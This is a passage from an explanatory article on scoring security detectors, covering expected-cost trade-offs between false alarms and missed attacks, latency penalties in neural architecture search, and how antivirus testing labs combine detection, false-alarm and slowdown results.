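Lines closer to the top left corner represent less total harm from errors. To find the best detector, a builder draws a line with this slope near that corner and moves it down and to the right until it touches a detector. In one of their examples, harmless items outnumber the others by five to one. The slope is 5 if both errors are equally bad, and 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The line from B to A has a slope of about 1.8, so a steeper line touches B first and a shallower one touches A first.

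Ulvila and Gaffney applied the method to a detector similar to one in a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The evaluation simulated a day's traffic on an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that a missed intrusion cost as much as 500 false alarms. The setting with the lowest expected cost then had an FPR of 0.015% and caught 72% of intrusions, which amounts to about 99 false alarms and 31 detections a day. Ignoring the alarms would have the lowest expected cost if the base rate were below about 7 in 100 million, and treating every session as an intrusion would if it were above 0.71%. They conclude that builders should not judge detectors by false-alarm rate alone or by the area under the ROC curve, because neither accounts for the costs and the base rate.

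The formula needs a known base rate and known costs. It also assumes that costs add up, so that the thousandth false alarm of the day costs the same as the first. This assumption fails when analysts run out of time, as the earlier example with a limit of 500 alerts showed. Axelsson expects that people who see mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. He cites old advice to burglars to try an alarmed building while it is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms at those hours are less likely to react to a real one. If analysts behave this way, a rise in FPR also raises the number of attacks that nobody acts on, so the two terms of the formula are no longer separate. Missed attacks can also vary widely in cost. Ulvila and Gaffney use an average over all levels of damage, which is adequate if the detectors being compared miss similar kinds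 of attack.

### Spam filters and the price of a lost message

Spam filtering was an early test of these ideas, with the costs the other way round, since losing a real email is usually worse than seeing a spam message. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, measured filters with three cost ratios, each tied to what happens to a blocked message:

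- If the filter returns the message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, and the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work, a wrongly blocked message costs as much as one missed spam message.
- If the filter returns the message in the same way but the sender's extra work counts, the cost is 9 missed spam messages.
- If the filter deletes the message, the cost is 999 missed spam messages. This followed an earlier experiment by Sahami and colleagues, who had blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being spam was above 99.9%.

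The filter also used the cost ratio, λ, as its threshold, and blocked a message when the odds that it was spam were more than λ to 1.

The test collection had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues scored each filter by dividing the cost of letting all the spam through by the cost of the filter's mistakes. A score above 1 means the filter is better than no filter. The best filters scored 5.66 at a cost ratio of 1 and 3.94 at a ratio of 9.

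When blocking one legitimate message counted as much as missing 999 spam messages, one version of the filter caught 73.8% of the spam with a precision of 99.4%. It caught 355 spam messages, missed 126 and blocked 2 legitimate ones, for a total penalty of 2 × 999 + 126 = 2,124. Using no filter had a penalty of only 481, so the filter's score was 481 / 2,124, or 0.23. Blocking a single legitimate message was enough to make a filter worse than none, because that alone added 999. Accuracy weighted by the same penalties was 99.912% with the filter and 99.980% without it, a gap that a reader could easily overlook.

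At this ratio, the only filters that did better than no filter used 300 words as evidence and reduced words to their base forms. They blocked no legitimate messages and caught about 63% of the spam. Filters that used a different number of words or were trained on less of the data did not beat having no filter. The researchers concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use if it deleted messages. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a companion study published the same year by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, used a ratio of 1 for a filter that only marks suspected spam. It found that which of two learning methods worked better depended on how people would use the filter.

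A later evaluation, *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, reports that filters can remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, such a filter is better than no filter as long as losing a legitimate message is less than 980 times as bad as receiving a spam message. With the 16.6% spam of the 2000 collection, that limit falls to about 195 times. The evaluation also suggests that the messages filters lose may tend to be less important, in which case giving every lost message the same weight overstates the harm.

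### Cost weighting in recent papers

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, define a weighted accuracy for classifiers in general. Each attack gets the weight w and each harmless item the weight 1 − w, with

w = C_miss / (C_miss + C_alarm)

Maximising weighted accuracy, in which each case counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong, is the same as minimising total cost, provided misses all have one fixed cost and false alarms another. For example, if 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, a classifier that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 80%, and one that finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms has 65%. Their weighted accuracies are about 31% and 71%. When the test set has a different base rate from the live data, the method adjusts the weights to compensate.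 In simulations where costs varied from case to case, weighted accuracy still tracked total cost well in almost all the settings tested.

Other security papers report the error rates separately and let readers decide how much each error matters. Tolay, for example, notes that someone who particularly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer a random forest (many decision trees that vote) to XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another. XGBoost had the higher accuracy on the balanced test, 98.38% against 98.35%. Its FPR was 0.46% and its recall 97.23%, against 0.23% and 96.93% for the random forest. These rates imply that, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, XGBoost is better only if a missed attack is more than about 790 times as bad as a false alarm.

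A third group uses the costs to choose a design. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) uses expected cost to decide how many honeypots (decoys that honest employees have no reason to touch) a company should set up, and how long to monitor them. As the relative cost of attack damage increased over three scenarios, the cheapest design's detection rate rose from 82% to 98% to 99.98%, while its probability of wrongly flagging a harmless employee rose from 3% to 25% to 58%. The last figure is a good reason to question the assumption that costs can simply be added, because a company that falsely accused most of its honest staff would probably pay far more than a fixed price per accusation.

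### What if nobody knows the costs?

The main objection to expected cost is that most operators know neither their base rate nor the cost of a missed attack. Researchers who use the formula largely agree. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, and Provost and Fawcett write that costs and class proportions are seldom known precisely and often change. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share cost data. They suggest that an organisation work through the steps of responding to an alarm, including any disruption to users, and use its own records to estimate the damage, with industry surveys as a rough guide.

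The objection is no reason to prefer a sum of accuracy and FPR, because the sum also implies a cost ratio, such as the 800 or 216 calculated earlier. An operator choosing between A and B may also need only a rough estimate, enough to tell which side of the break-even point she is on. Suppose she thinks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 items are attacks. With $20 per false alarm, the break-even damage from a missed attack is about $112,000 at the lower base rate and $1,100 at the higher one. If a typical missed attack would cost her millions, she should choose A, and if it would cost a few hundred dollars, she should choose B. For anything between the two limits, she needs a better estimate of the base rate, whichever formula she uses.

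*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates for this reason. It also notes that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate and therefore precision. Lombardo and colleagues suggest averaging the weighted accuracy over a range of possible costs. This gives a single number, but someone has to choose how likely each cost is. Provost and Fawcett suggest keeping every detector that could have the lowest cost under some conditions, then picking one when the system is in use and the conditions are clearer.

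*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether an odd sensor reading came from a worn part, the weather or an attack. It recalculated expected cost for 144 combinations of base rate, error costs and the effectiveness of human review, with the cost of a missed attack ranging from 20 to 600 and the base rate from 0.5% to 10%. In every combination, one of the study's own variants had the lowest expected cost, so uncertainty about costs did not affect the choice between these variants and the older methods.

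The best variant depended on the setting. Waiting six hours before deciding won in 113 settings, and deciding at the time of the alarm won in the other 31. However, the cost model had no penalty for waiting. According to the study, deciding at the time of the alarm becomes better if each extra hour of an attack does more than roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the damage of a missed attack.

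## How should latency enter the score?

Expected cost covers a detector's errors but not the time its verdicts take. The score S from the three-detector example subtracts w3 · latency, so every extra millisecond lowers the score by the same amount, whether latency rises from 5 ms to 6 ms or from 500 ms to 501 ms. Few deployments work like that, because a verdict that arrives before some deadline is often as good as an instant one, while a later verdict may be useless. *MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for language models that run on phones: users can tolerate waiting 4 seconds for the first piece of an answer, but not 10 seconds. A linear penalty would make the 4-second wait 40% as bad as the 10-second one.

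### What a late verdict costs

An inline detector holds each item of traffic until it has inspected it, and some products limit how long that can take. Cisco's *Packet latency thresholding* describes a firewall setting that starts a timer when the firewall begins to decode a packet and checks it after decoding and after each detection rule. If the packet has taken too long, the firewall stops inspecting it and skips the remaining rules. The documentation warns that uninspected packets could contain attacks. A related setting, described in Cisco's *Packet and intrusion rule latency threshold configuration*, temporarily suspends a rule that is too slow several times in a row. The packet settings are off by default, according to Cisco's *Packet latency thresholding notes*.

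With such a setting, latency causes missed attacks only when it exceeds the time limit. Suppose a detector misses 1.0% of attacks when it has unlimited time, and 2% of attack packets reach the time limit before the rule that would have caught them. The miss rate is then about 3.0%. An attacker who knows how to make packets slow to inspect could raise it further.

Latency also depends on load. If detector A handles one item at a time and takes 40 ms for each, it can process 25 items a second. When 30 arrive every second, the queue grows by 5 a second, and after a minute a new item has 300 others ahead of it and waits 12 seconds. Detector B, at 5 ms per item, would be busy only 15% of the time under the same load. Once A is overloaded, it has to delay traffic, drop it or let it through unchecked.

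A passive detector inspects a copy of the traffic, so it doesn't delay users, but it can still lose packets, and it can't detect an attack in packets it never receives. Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest*, ran a prototype on ordinary traffic and recorded 4,732 dropped packets out of about 1.95 million, but did not isolate the cause.

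False alarms can also cause delay if the network slows down whatever the detector flags. *NOS-Gate* (2026) tested this for home gateways by replaying traffic with several detectors, all set to an FPR of 0.1%. Compared with no intervention, the NOS detector cut the 99.9th percentile of queueing delay by about 3.24 ms, while KitNET and an autoencoder raised it by 0.30 ms and 0.91 ms, probably because they flagged the wrong traffic more often. A benchmark of the detector's own running time would not show this effect.

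### Which latency to measure

Suppose one detector takes 10 ms for every item, and another takes 5 ms for 98 items out of 100 and 255 ms for the other two. Both have a mean of 10 ms, so a penalty on mean latency treats them as equal. With a 100 ms deadline, the first is never late, but the second is late for 2% of items. If loading a web page triggers 50 checks by the second detector, about 64% of pages have at least one slow check. The median is even more misleading than the mean, because it makes the second detector look twice as fast. The 99th percentile is 10 ms for the first and 255 ms for the second.

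Batch size can matter more than the choice of model. Tang and colleagues timed one random forest on prepared records of network connections, called flows:

| Flows per batch | Reported time per flow | Time for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1 ms | 49 ms |
| 32 | 1.91 ms | 61 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.066 ms | 68 ms |

The last column is the product of the first two. Batching cuts the time per flow by a factor of about 744, to 0.066 ms, but each flow still waits for its batch to fill and then another 68 ms for a verdict. At 100 flows a second, filling a batch of 1,024 takes about 10 seconds. Time per flow measures throughput, so using it as the latency term in a score rewards large batches even though they delay verdicts. Tang and colleagues point out that their timings also leave out packet capture and feature computation, so they are not end-to-end latency.

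Builders also have to decide whether latency includes the time taken to explain a decision. In the comparison of XGBoost and a random forest described earlier, the random forest had half the false-positive rate. Tolay also timed TreeSHAP, which explains a tree model's decision by giving each feature a share of it. Explaining 5,000 decisions took 700.8 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, or about 140 ms and 0.3 ms each. If analysts need an explanation with every alert, the random forest is much slower. These times apply only to the computer Tolay used.

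A model's operation count predicts its latency too poorly to replace timing it on the target device. Across 100 language-model designs on a Samsung phone, Huang and colleagues found that measured latency had rank correlations of only 0.40 to 0.55 with both parameter count and arithmetic operation count.

### Four penalty shapes

Let L be the latency and T the target, here 30 ms. Accuracy stands for whatever measure of detection quality the builder prefers. Four common forms are:

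- **Linear penalty:** accuracy − λ · L/T
- **Penalty above the target:** accuracy − λ · max(0, L − T)/T
- **Product:** accuracy · (L/T)^w, with w negative
- **Hard limit:** accuracy if L ≤ T, otherwise the candidate is out

The table applies them to the three detectors, with λ = 0.2 and w = −0.07.

| Form | A (98.0%, 40 ms) | B (96.9%, 5 ms) | C (97.4%, 26 ms) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 0.713 | 0.936 | 0.801 | B, C, A |
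| Penalty above the target | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.974 | C, B, A |
| Product | 0.960 | 1.098 | 0.984 | B, C, A |
| Hard limit | out | 0.969 | 0.974 | C, B |

With the linear penalty and the product, the score keeps rising as latency falls below the target, so B wins because it is 25 ms faster than necessary. The other two forms give no credit for that extra speed, so C wins as the more accurate of the two detectors that meet the target. C is the right choice if nobody benefits from a verdict before 30 ms.

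The coefficient λ still matters in the soft forms. With a penalty above the target, A wins if λ is below 0.018, because the penalty for its 10 ms overrun is then smaller than its lead of 0.6 points over C. With the linear penalty, A wins if λ is below about 0.009, B wins above that, and C never wins. Only the hard limit needs no coefficient, but it needs a defensible T and the right latency figure. The latencies in the table are medians, so half of C's verdicts take longer than 26 ms. If the 30 ms target applies to the 99th percentile, C may well fail it.

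Real scores sometimes mix these forms. In *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026) search for small image classifiers. They subtract 0.2 · (latency/budget) from every candidate's accuracy but penalise memory only above its budget. A network that uses its whole latency budget therefore loses the equivalent of 20 points of accuracy, while one that uses its whole memory budget loses nothing. They adapted the reward from an earlier system that applied the full memory penalty to any overrun. In their version the penalty grows with the overrun, so the search can distinguish small overruns from large ones.

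### MnasNet and the exponent −0.07

*MnasNet* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made the product form well known. This Google project used neural architecture search, an automated search for network designs, to find image classifiers that run on phones. A controller proposed about 8,000 networks, and the system trained each one briefly and timed it on a Pixel phone, one image at a time. The controller learned from these results to propose networks with a higher reward, accuracy · (L/T)^w.

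To set w, Tan and colleagues started from an observation: doubling a network's latency usually brought about 5% more accuracy, in relative terms. They wanted two networks on that trade-off to get the same reward. If the first has accuracy a and latency l, and the second has accuracy 1.05a and latency 2l, then

1.05a · (2l/T)^w = a · (l/T)^w

The terms a and (l/T)^w cancel, leaving 1.05 · 2^w = 1, so w = −log₂(1.05), or about −0.07.

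This exponent reflects how much accuracy slower networks gained in 2018, not how much a user minds waiting. It also suits detectors badly. B is already 96.9% accurate, so even a perfect detector would be only 3.2% more accurate in relative terms, too little to offset a single doubling of latency. With w = −0.07, B scores higher than a perfect detector that takes more than about 8 ms, even though the target is 30 ms.

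Near-equal rewards suited the original purpose, because Tan and colleagues wanted several good networks from one search. With a target of 75 ms, they got networks at 78, 84 and 103 ms, with accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 76.7%. The rewards calculated from these final figures are 0.7499, 0.7500 and 0.7502, so a network that exceeds the target by 37% scores almost the same as one close to it.

### Why TuNAS replaced the reward

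That is a problem for a builder who needs a particular latency. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, describe TuNAS, a later Google search system. With an exponent of −0.07 and a target of 84 ms, five identical searches returned networks between 74 and 82 ms. To get close to the target, they had to try seven exponents from −0.03 to −0.09, which took seven times as much computation. They had to tune the exponent again whenever they changed the search space or the training set-up.

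They explain this with a plot of accuracy against latency. Points with the same reward lie on a smooth curve, and the winning network is where the highest such curve touches the front of best available networks. If the curve and the front have nearly the same slope, a small shift in the front moves the point of contact a long way.

Tan and colleagues also describe a stricter version of the reward, which sets the exponent to 0 below the target and to a large negative number above it. In principle, this should select the most accurate network that meets the target. But the controller samples networks using probabilities it learns for each design choice, so if it aims for the target, some of those networks will exceed it. When the penalty was large, the controller learned to sample networks well below the target, near 75 ms for a target of about 85 ms.

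Bender and colleagues replaced both with

accuracy + β · |L/T − 1|

where β is negative. This penalises any distance from the target in either direction. Networks found with it had a latency of 84.1 ± 0.4 ms, compared with 79.5 ± 3.3 ms for the soft reward, and their test accuracy was about the same (75.0% and 74.8%). One value of β worked for all their classification searches.

The new reward is based on the assumption that slower networks are usually more accurate, so a network that finishes early could have used the remaining time to improve its accuracy. That is reasonable when the search can enlarge the network to fill the time, but not when ranking finished detectors. With a 30 ms target, any negative β ranks A above B because A's 40 ms is closer to the target than B's 5 ms, even though A misses the target and B easily meets it.

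### Hardware-aware search in 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems let the builder set a target latency in milliseconds instead of a weight. *Exploring Deep-to-Shallow Transformable Neural Networks for Intelligent Embedded Systems*, a 2025 paper on embedded networks, keeps a latency penalty with a coefficient λ but adjusts λ during the search. λ rises when the predicted latency is above the target, which pushes the search towards faster networks, and falls when it is below. The search ends close to the target, so the builder doesn't have to try several coefficients.

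Others set limits on latency. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI discards candidate language models that exceed the device's limits on response time or memory, then compares the rest. *Puzzle* (2024) sets a maximum latency per batch and a minimum throughput, because larger batches usually raise both latency and throughput. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same framework to compress a large language model, aiming to double server throughput while still giving each user at least 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

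Huang and colleagues had a latency limit that depended on the product and could change, so they applied it last. They first measured about 800 designs on a phone to build a model of latency, then used the model to map the trade-off between latency and quality. Linear penalties are still used, for example in the 2026 reward used by Brandimarte and colleagues.

### An intrusion detector that charges its models for time

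A security system from Politecnico di Milano uses the linear form. Alessi and Fugini, in *Dynamic Multi-Objective Ensemble Control for Cost-Aware Intrusion Detection Systems*, combine several classifiers whose weighted votes decide whether a flow is an attack. After every 2,500 flows, a controller decides which classifiers should keep voting. It gives classifier k in window j the utility

U = S − γ · C

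where S is the classifier's F1 score on that window, C is its normalised cost and γ is the weight on cost. The cost combines the time to classify a flow with a share of the training time. Alessi and Fugini explain that γ = 0 would favour heavy neural networks even where a simple model is enough, but they do not report the value they used.

The value of γ could decide the ranking. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, took 0.36 ms per flow, and XGBoost took about 50 ms. If C were latency divided by 50 ms, XGBoost would need an F1 score about 1 point higher than logistic regression to rank above it with γ = 0.01, and about 10 points higher with γ = 0.1.

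The paper's abstract describes the utility as based on accuracy, diversity and latency, but the controller checks diversity with a separate rule. It goes through the classifiers in order of utility and lets a classifier vote if adding it raises the joint AUROC by more than 0.05, or if its predictions have a correlation below 0.95 with the average of the current voters. A classifier that fails both tests goes into a "shadow" state, where it keeps learning but doesn't vote. If its utility is very low, the controller disables it.

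The tests used streams of 100,000 flows from public data sets, 60,000 for initial training and 40,000 for evaluation. Detailed results cover UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, which contains many denial-of-service attacks. On average, 3.1 classifiers voted at a time, out of six on UNSW-NB15 and five on CIC-IDS-2017. On CIC-IDS-2017, the controller disabled XGBoost because its benefit did not justify the resources it used. It also disabled an adaptive random forest, which took 4.62 ms per flow, after the second window because its FPR was 0.38.

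The ensemble had the highest accuracy, precision and F1 score on CIC-IDS-2017. However, its area under the precision-recall curve was only slightly higher than that of logistic regression alone (0.9999 against 0.9994), and its false-positive rate, 0.08, was also higher. An operator who cares about false alarms and speed might use logistic regression in that case.

The 0.05 threshold explains little about which classifiers were selected on that data set. Logistic regression alone had an AUROC of 0.997, so once it was included in the vote, another classifier could add at most about 0.003. Any further classifiers had to be added under the correlation rule, and a classifier can have a low correlation with the others just because it is wrong.

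The latency penalty on each classifier also doesn't match how latency adds up. The classifiers run in parallel, so the ensemble takes as long as its slowest classifier plus about 2%. Adding logistic regression to a group that already includes the adaptive random forest adds almost no time, and removing one of two 50 ms classifiers saves none. A penalty on each classifier makes more sense for limiting processor use. If the aim is to meet a deadline, the controller could exclude any classifier that exceeds it and rank the rest by F1 score.

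Even the 50 ms may depend as much on how it was measured as on XGBoost. Alessi and Fugini report the average time for a single flow, and the random forest that Tang and colleagues timed took 49 ms for one flow but only 61 ms for 32. If XGBoost has a similar fixed overhead per call, small batches would let it handle far more traffic for little extra delay, and the controller would have less reason to disable it.

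## How do antivirus testing laboratories combine detection, false alarms and slowdown?

Antivirus testing laboratories rate products on the same three objectives as the score S: how much malware a product stops, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much it slows the computer down. AV-TEST, SE Labs and AV-Comparatives each combine their results for home antivirus products differently. AV-TEST adds up points for all three objectives. SE Labs adds points for detection and false alarms but leaves out speed. AV-Comparatives uses a grid of detection against false alarms to decide each product's award, and tests speed separately.

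### AV-TEST: three scales of six points

AV-TEST gives each product up to 6 points each for protection, performance and usability, which mainly covers false alarms. According to AV-TEST's *Certified Security*, a Windows product earns the lab's seal of approval with at least 10 of the 18 points and the label "TOP PRODUCT" with at least 17.5.

AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes a protection score with two parts. In the first, a real-world test, the lab opens websites and emails carrying malware that it discovered no more than 24 hours earlier, and records whether the product blocks each attack completely, partly or not at all. In the second, the product scans widespread malicious programs from the previous four weeks, and the lab then runs any that the scan missed.

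AV-TEST measures performance by timing everyday tasks, such as opening websites, installing programs and copying files, first on a computer without security software and then with the product installed. The difference is the slowdown. It measures usability by counting false alarms on several hundred popular websites, on a large archive of harmless files, and while common programs are being installed and used.

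AV-TEST describes these measurements in detail but gives no formula for turning them into points, though its results show part of the conversion. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports both the measurements and the points for the March/April 2026 test of 14 products. Eight products detected everything. Kaspersky, Microsoft and Avira each scored 99.7% or 99.9% in one part of the test and still got all 6 points for protection. Malwarebytes got 5.5, K7 got 5 and EnigmaSoft got 4.5, after ratings that fell as low as 91.7% in parts of the test.

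The usability scale was much stricter on EnigmaSoft. The product flagged 15 of about 1.5 million harmless files, or roughly one in 100,000, and blocked two legitimate programs. These errors took 2.5 points off its usability score, leaving it with 3.5, while products with one or two false alarms kept all 6. EnigmaSoft lost 1.5 points for its failures to detect malware.

AV-TEST's *Endurance test*, which ran from January 2014 to February 2015, reduced 19,000 measurements per product to 35 findings and then to a single number. The endurance tests of those years converted slowdown into load points, with one point for a slowdown of up to 20%, two for 21% to 40%, and so on up to five. A product that slowed file copying by 1% therefore got the same rating as one that slowed it by 20%, while a product that slowed it by 21% was rated a full point worse.

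In the current scheme, a product can lose only half a point in total and still reach 17.5, so it needs at least 5.5 in every category and can hardly make up for a weakness. The seal requires only 10 points, and AV-TEST states no minimum for any category, so a product with 6 points for performance, 4 for usability and none for protection would qualify under the published rule. In the tests of September/October 2025, January/February 2026 and March/April 2026, however, the lowest protection score was 4.5.

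Between the thresholds, a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another. In the January/February results from AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirussoftware for home users* (2026), Trend Micro scored 4.5 for protection and Avira scored 4.5 for performance. Each scored 6 in the other two categories, so both totalled 16.5. Someone with a new computer and careless habits should probably prefer Avira, and someone with an old computer might prefer Trend Micro. In September/October 2025, AV-TEST gave EnigmaSoft 5.5 for protection and Point Wild 4.5, but EnigmaSoft finished 1.5 points behind in total because of its false alarms.

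Even when three six-point scales have equal weights, the trade-offs between them depend on how many missed attacks, false alarms or percentage points of slowdown lower a score by half a point. A buyer can't work out those trade-offs without knowing the conversion.

The total also separates products poorly, so it works better as a pass mark than as a ranking. Eight of the 14 products in March/April 2026 got the full 18 points and four more got 17.5, so 12 of them earned the top label. The same was true in 2012, when all but one of the 31 products tested reached the pass mark of 11 points, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Test releases latest results* (2012).

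### SE Labs: points for threats and for legitimate software

SE Labs gives points for each of 100 threats and each of 100 legitimate programs and websites, then adds the two totals. Its rules for threats are in SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026), which covers April to June 2026:

| What the product did | Points |
|---|---|
| Detected the threat | +1 |
| Blocked it before it could do anything | +2 |
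| Neutralised it after it had started | +1 |
| Removed all significant traces | +1 |
| Kept blocking a threat without removing it | −2 |
| Let the threat compromise the computer | −5 |

The published totals imply that a product earns 4 points for detecting and blocking a threat, including 1 for removing traces, so the maximum for 100 threats is 400. An undetected compromise scores −5, which is 9 points worse than a clean block. In targeted attacks, where the testers act as hackers, the loss depends on how far they get. They deduct 1 point for learning about the system, 1 for stealing a document, 2 for gaining full control of the system and 1 for using that control, for example to steal passwords.

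For legitimate software, SE Labs multiplies an interaction rating by a popularity rating. The interaction rating runs from 2, if the product allows the program without bothering the user, to −2, if it calls the program malicious and blocks it. The popularity rating runs from 1 for obscure programs to 5 for very popular ones. SE Labs gives a rare Iranian dating toolbar for an old browser as an example of the former and Microsoft Word as an example of the latter. A product that blocks a very popular program as malware scores −10 instead of +10, a loss of 20 points, while blocking an obscure one loses only 4.

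One wrongly blocked popular program can thus cost more than two compromised computers. Webroot blocked one legitimate item and lost exactly 20 points.

The table shows five of the eleven products from that test. The maximum for legitimate software was 680, so the highest possible total was 1,080. (The popularity figures in the appendix give 640, the maximum in an earlier test, and look like a leftover.)

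| Product | Threats stopped | Legitimate items blocked | Protection points | Legitimate-software points | Total | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 100 | 0 | 400 | 680 | 1,080 | AAA |
| Scanguard | 94 | 0 | 345 | 680 | 1,025 | AAA |
| Malwarebytes | 99 | 3 | 391 | 628 | 1,019 | AA |
| TotalAV | 94 | 2 | 345 | 640 | 985 | AA |
| Webroot | 90 | 1 | 323 | 660 | 983 | AA |

Scanguard got a higher award than Malwarebytes, although it let six threats compromise the computer, including two targeted attacks. Malwarebytes let through one threat and was one of only two products to stop all 25 targeted attacks. Scanguard lost 55 points for its failures on threats. Malwarebytes lost 9 points for its one compromise and 52 for wrongly blocking three items, which left it 6 points behind.

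The order depends on the share of the total that protection carries, here 400 out of 1,080, or 37%. Malwarebytes has 97.75% of the available protection points and Scanguard 86.25%. For legitimate software, they have 92.35% and 100%. If protection has a weight of w and legitimate software 1 − w, Malwarebytes leads when

w · (97.75 − 86.25) > (1 − w) · (100 − 92.35)

which holds for any w above about 40%. A buyer who cares equally about stopping threats and leaving legitimate software alone would put Malwarebytes ahead.

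Protection's 37% share of the total score depends on which legitimate programs the testers picked. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2025) lists a maximum of 640 points for legitimate software in September 2025, which gave protection a 38.5% share. If both tests used 100 legitimate items, the items' average popularity rating rose from 3.2 to 3.4, and that alone reduced protection's share. The reduction is about half of what would reverse the ranking of Malwarebytes and Scanguard.

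Chance also affects the result. A product can lose at most 20 points on a single item, so Malwarebytes must have lost at least 12 on each of the three it blocked. It would have finished ahead of Scanguard if it had allowed any one of them, or if Scanguard had missed one more threat. A difference of one item in 100 is too small to show which product is better, but it decided which one got AAA.

There is still a good case for SE Labs' approach. Wrongly blocking a popular program does real harm, and a home user has no IT department to fix it. The weights also look less strange given that home users encounter far more legitimate software than malware, whereas the test has equal numbers of threats and legitimate items. Suppose someone opens 50 legitimate programs or websites for every threat. A rise of one percentage point in the share of popular items blocked then affects 50 times as many events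 as the same rise in compromises. The score falls by 20 points for the rise in blocked items and 9 for the rise in compromises, which makes one compromise 9/20 × 50 = 22.5 times as bad as one blocked program. That ratio is more sensible than the points suggest, although a victim of stolen bank passwords might still find it low.

SE Labs also publishes all the components, and invites readers who worry more or less about false positives to "assign your own weightings". Readers can calculate the 40% threshold from its published figures alone. AMTSO, the industry's standards body, found that the test met its standard (*SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection*, 2026). I would object to the award rather than the data, since most buyers will see the AAA and few will redo the calculation.

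### AV-Comparatives: a grid with edges

AV-Comparatives avoids adding detection and false alarms together. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the lab ran 20 products against 10,000 malware samples in March 2026 and counted their false alarms on a set of clean files. The protection rate is the share of samples blocked, plus half the share where the outcome depends on the user's decision. The testers then sort the rates into up to four groups with the help of hierarchical clustering, a statistical method that puts similar values together. The group and the number of false alarms determine the award:

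| False alarms | Group 4 (lowest) | Group 3 | Group 2 | Group 1 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Tested | Standard | Advanced | Advanced+ |
| 11–20 | Tested | Tested | Standard | Advanced |
| 21–40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Standard |
| Over 40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

In a grid like this, better detection can make up for false alarms only when it moves a product into a better detection group. A group 2 product with few false alarms gets the same award as a group 1 product with many. Above 40 false alarms, better detection doesn't improve a product's award.

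F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate in the test, 99.98%, but each raised 19 false alarms and was rated Advanced. Microsoft had a lower protection rate, 99.93%, but raised only 3 false alarms and was rated Advanced+. Microsoft let 7 samples infect the computer, compared with 2 each for F-Secure and TotalAV, and raised 16 fewer false alarms than either. On those counts alone, F-Secure is the better choice if an infection is more than 16/5 = 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would say it is, but a test with 10,000 malware samples exaggerates how often people encounter malware, so this calculation does not prove the grid wrong.

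All 14 products in group 1 had rates between 99.91% and 99.98%, so their awards depended only on how many false alarms they raised. The next-best rate was 99.59%, which the testers put in group 3, so group 2 was empty.

The false-alarm bands have sharp cutoffs. Fortect, with 10 false alarms and a rate of 99.95%, got Advanced+. McAfee stopped two more samples but had 14 false alarms, and got Advanced. Fortect would have lost its top award with one more false alarm. F-Secure could have cut its false alarms from 19 to 11 without gaining anything. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to remove one false alarm if they have 11, but little reason to remove a few if they have 19.

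Small differences near a cutoff can also reflect luck in which clean files the lab chose. AAP's *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* reports that TotalAV got the top award in a different AV-Comparatives test, which covered web-based threats from February to May 2026.

The boundaries between protection groups cause less trouble, because clustering tends to put them in gaps between products. But a product's group can depend on its competitors, as with the min-max scaling of the three detectors. The testers can also depart from the clusters. For instance, if every product did badly, the best ones would not necessarily get the highest award.

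The ranking of the three detectors can depend on where the category boundaries fall. Suppose a grid puts miss rates up to 4% in group 1 and 4% to 8% in group 2, and counts false-positive rates up to 2% as few and 2% to 5% as many. Detector C gets Advanced+ with a 3.4% miss rate and a 1.8% false-positive rate. A loses a level for its 3.0% false-positive rate, and B loses one for missing 6.0% of attacks. C ranks first, although it never had the lowest expected cost. If the boundary for few false alarms were 1.5% instead of 2%, C would drop a level too and all three would tie.

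SE Labs weights false alarms by the popularity of the flagged file, but AV-Comparatives counts them all equally. AV-Comparatives argues in *Details of False Alarms* (2026) that a detection rule that flags a rare file today can flag a widely used one tomorrow, so every false alarm is evidence of a problem. It tolerates 10 false alarms before lowering an award. A few vendors sometimes object that a flagged program is too new, too old or too little used to matter, but the lab usually rejects these objections because they could excuse almost any false alarm. SE Labs' weighting measures the harm that users suffered in the test, while AV-Comparatives' count is closer to a measure of how careless the detection rules are. Buyers need to know the harm, but the count is harder for vendors to argue down.

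### Speed as a separate test

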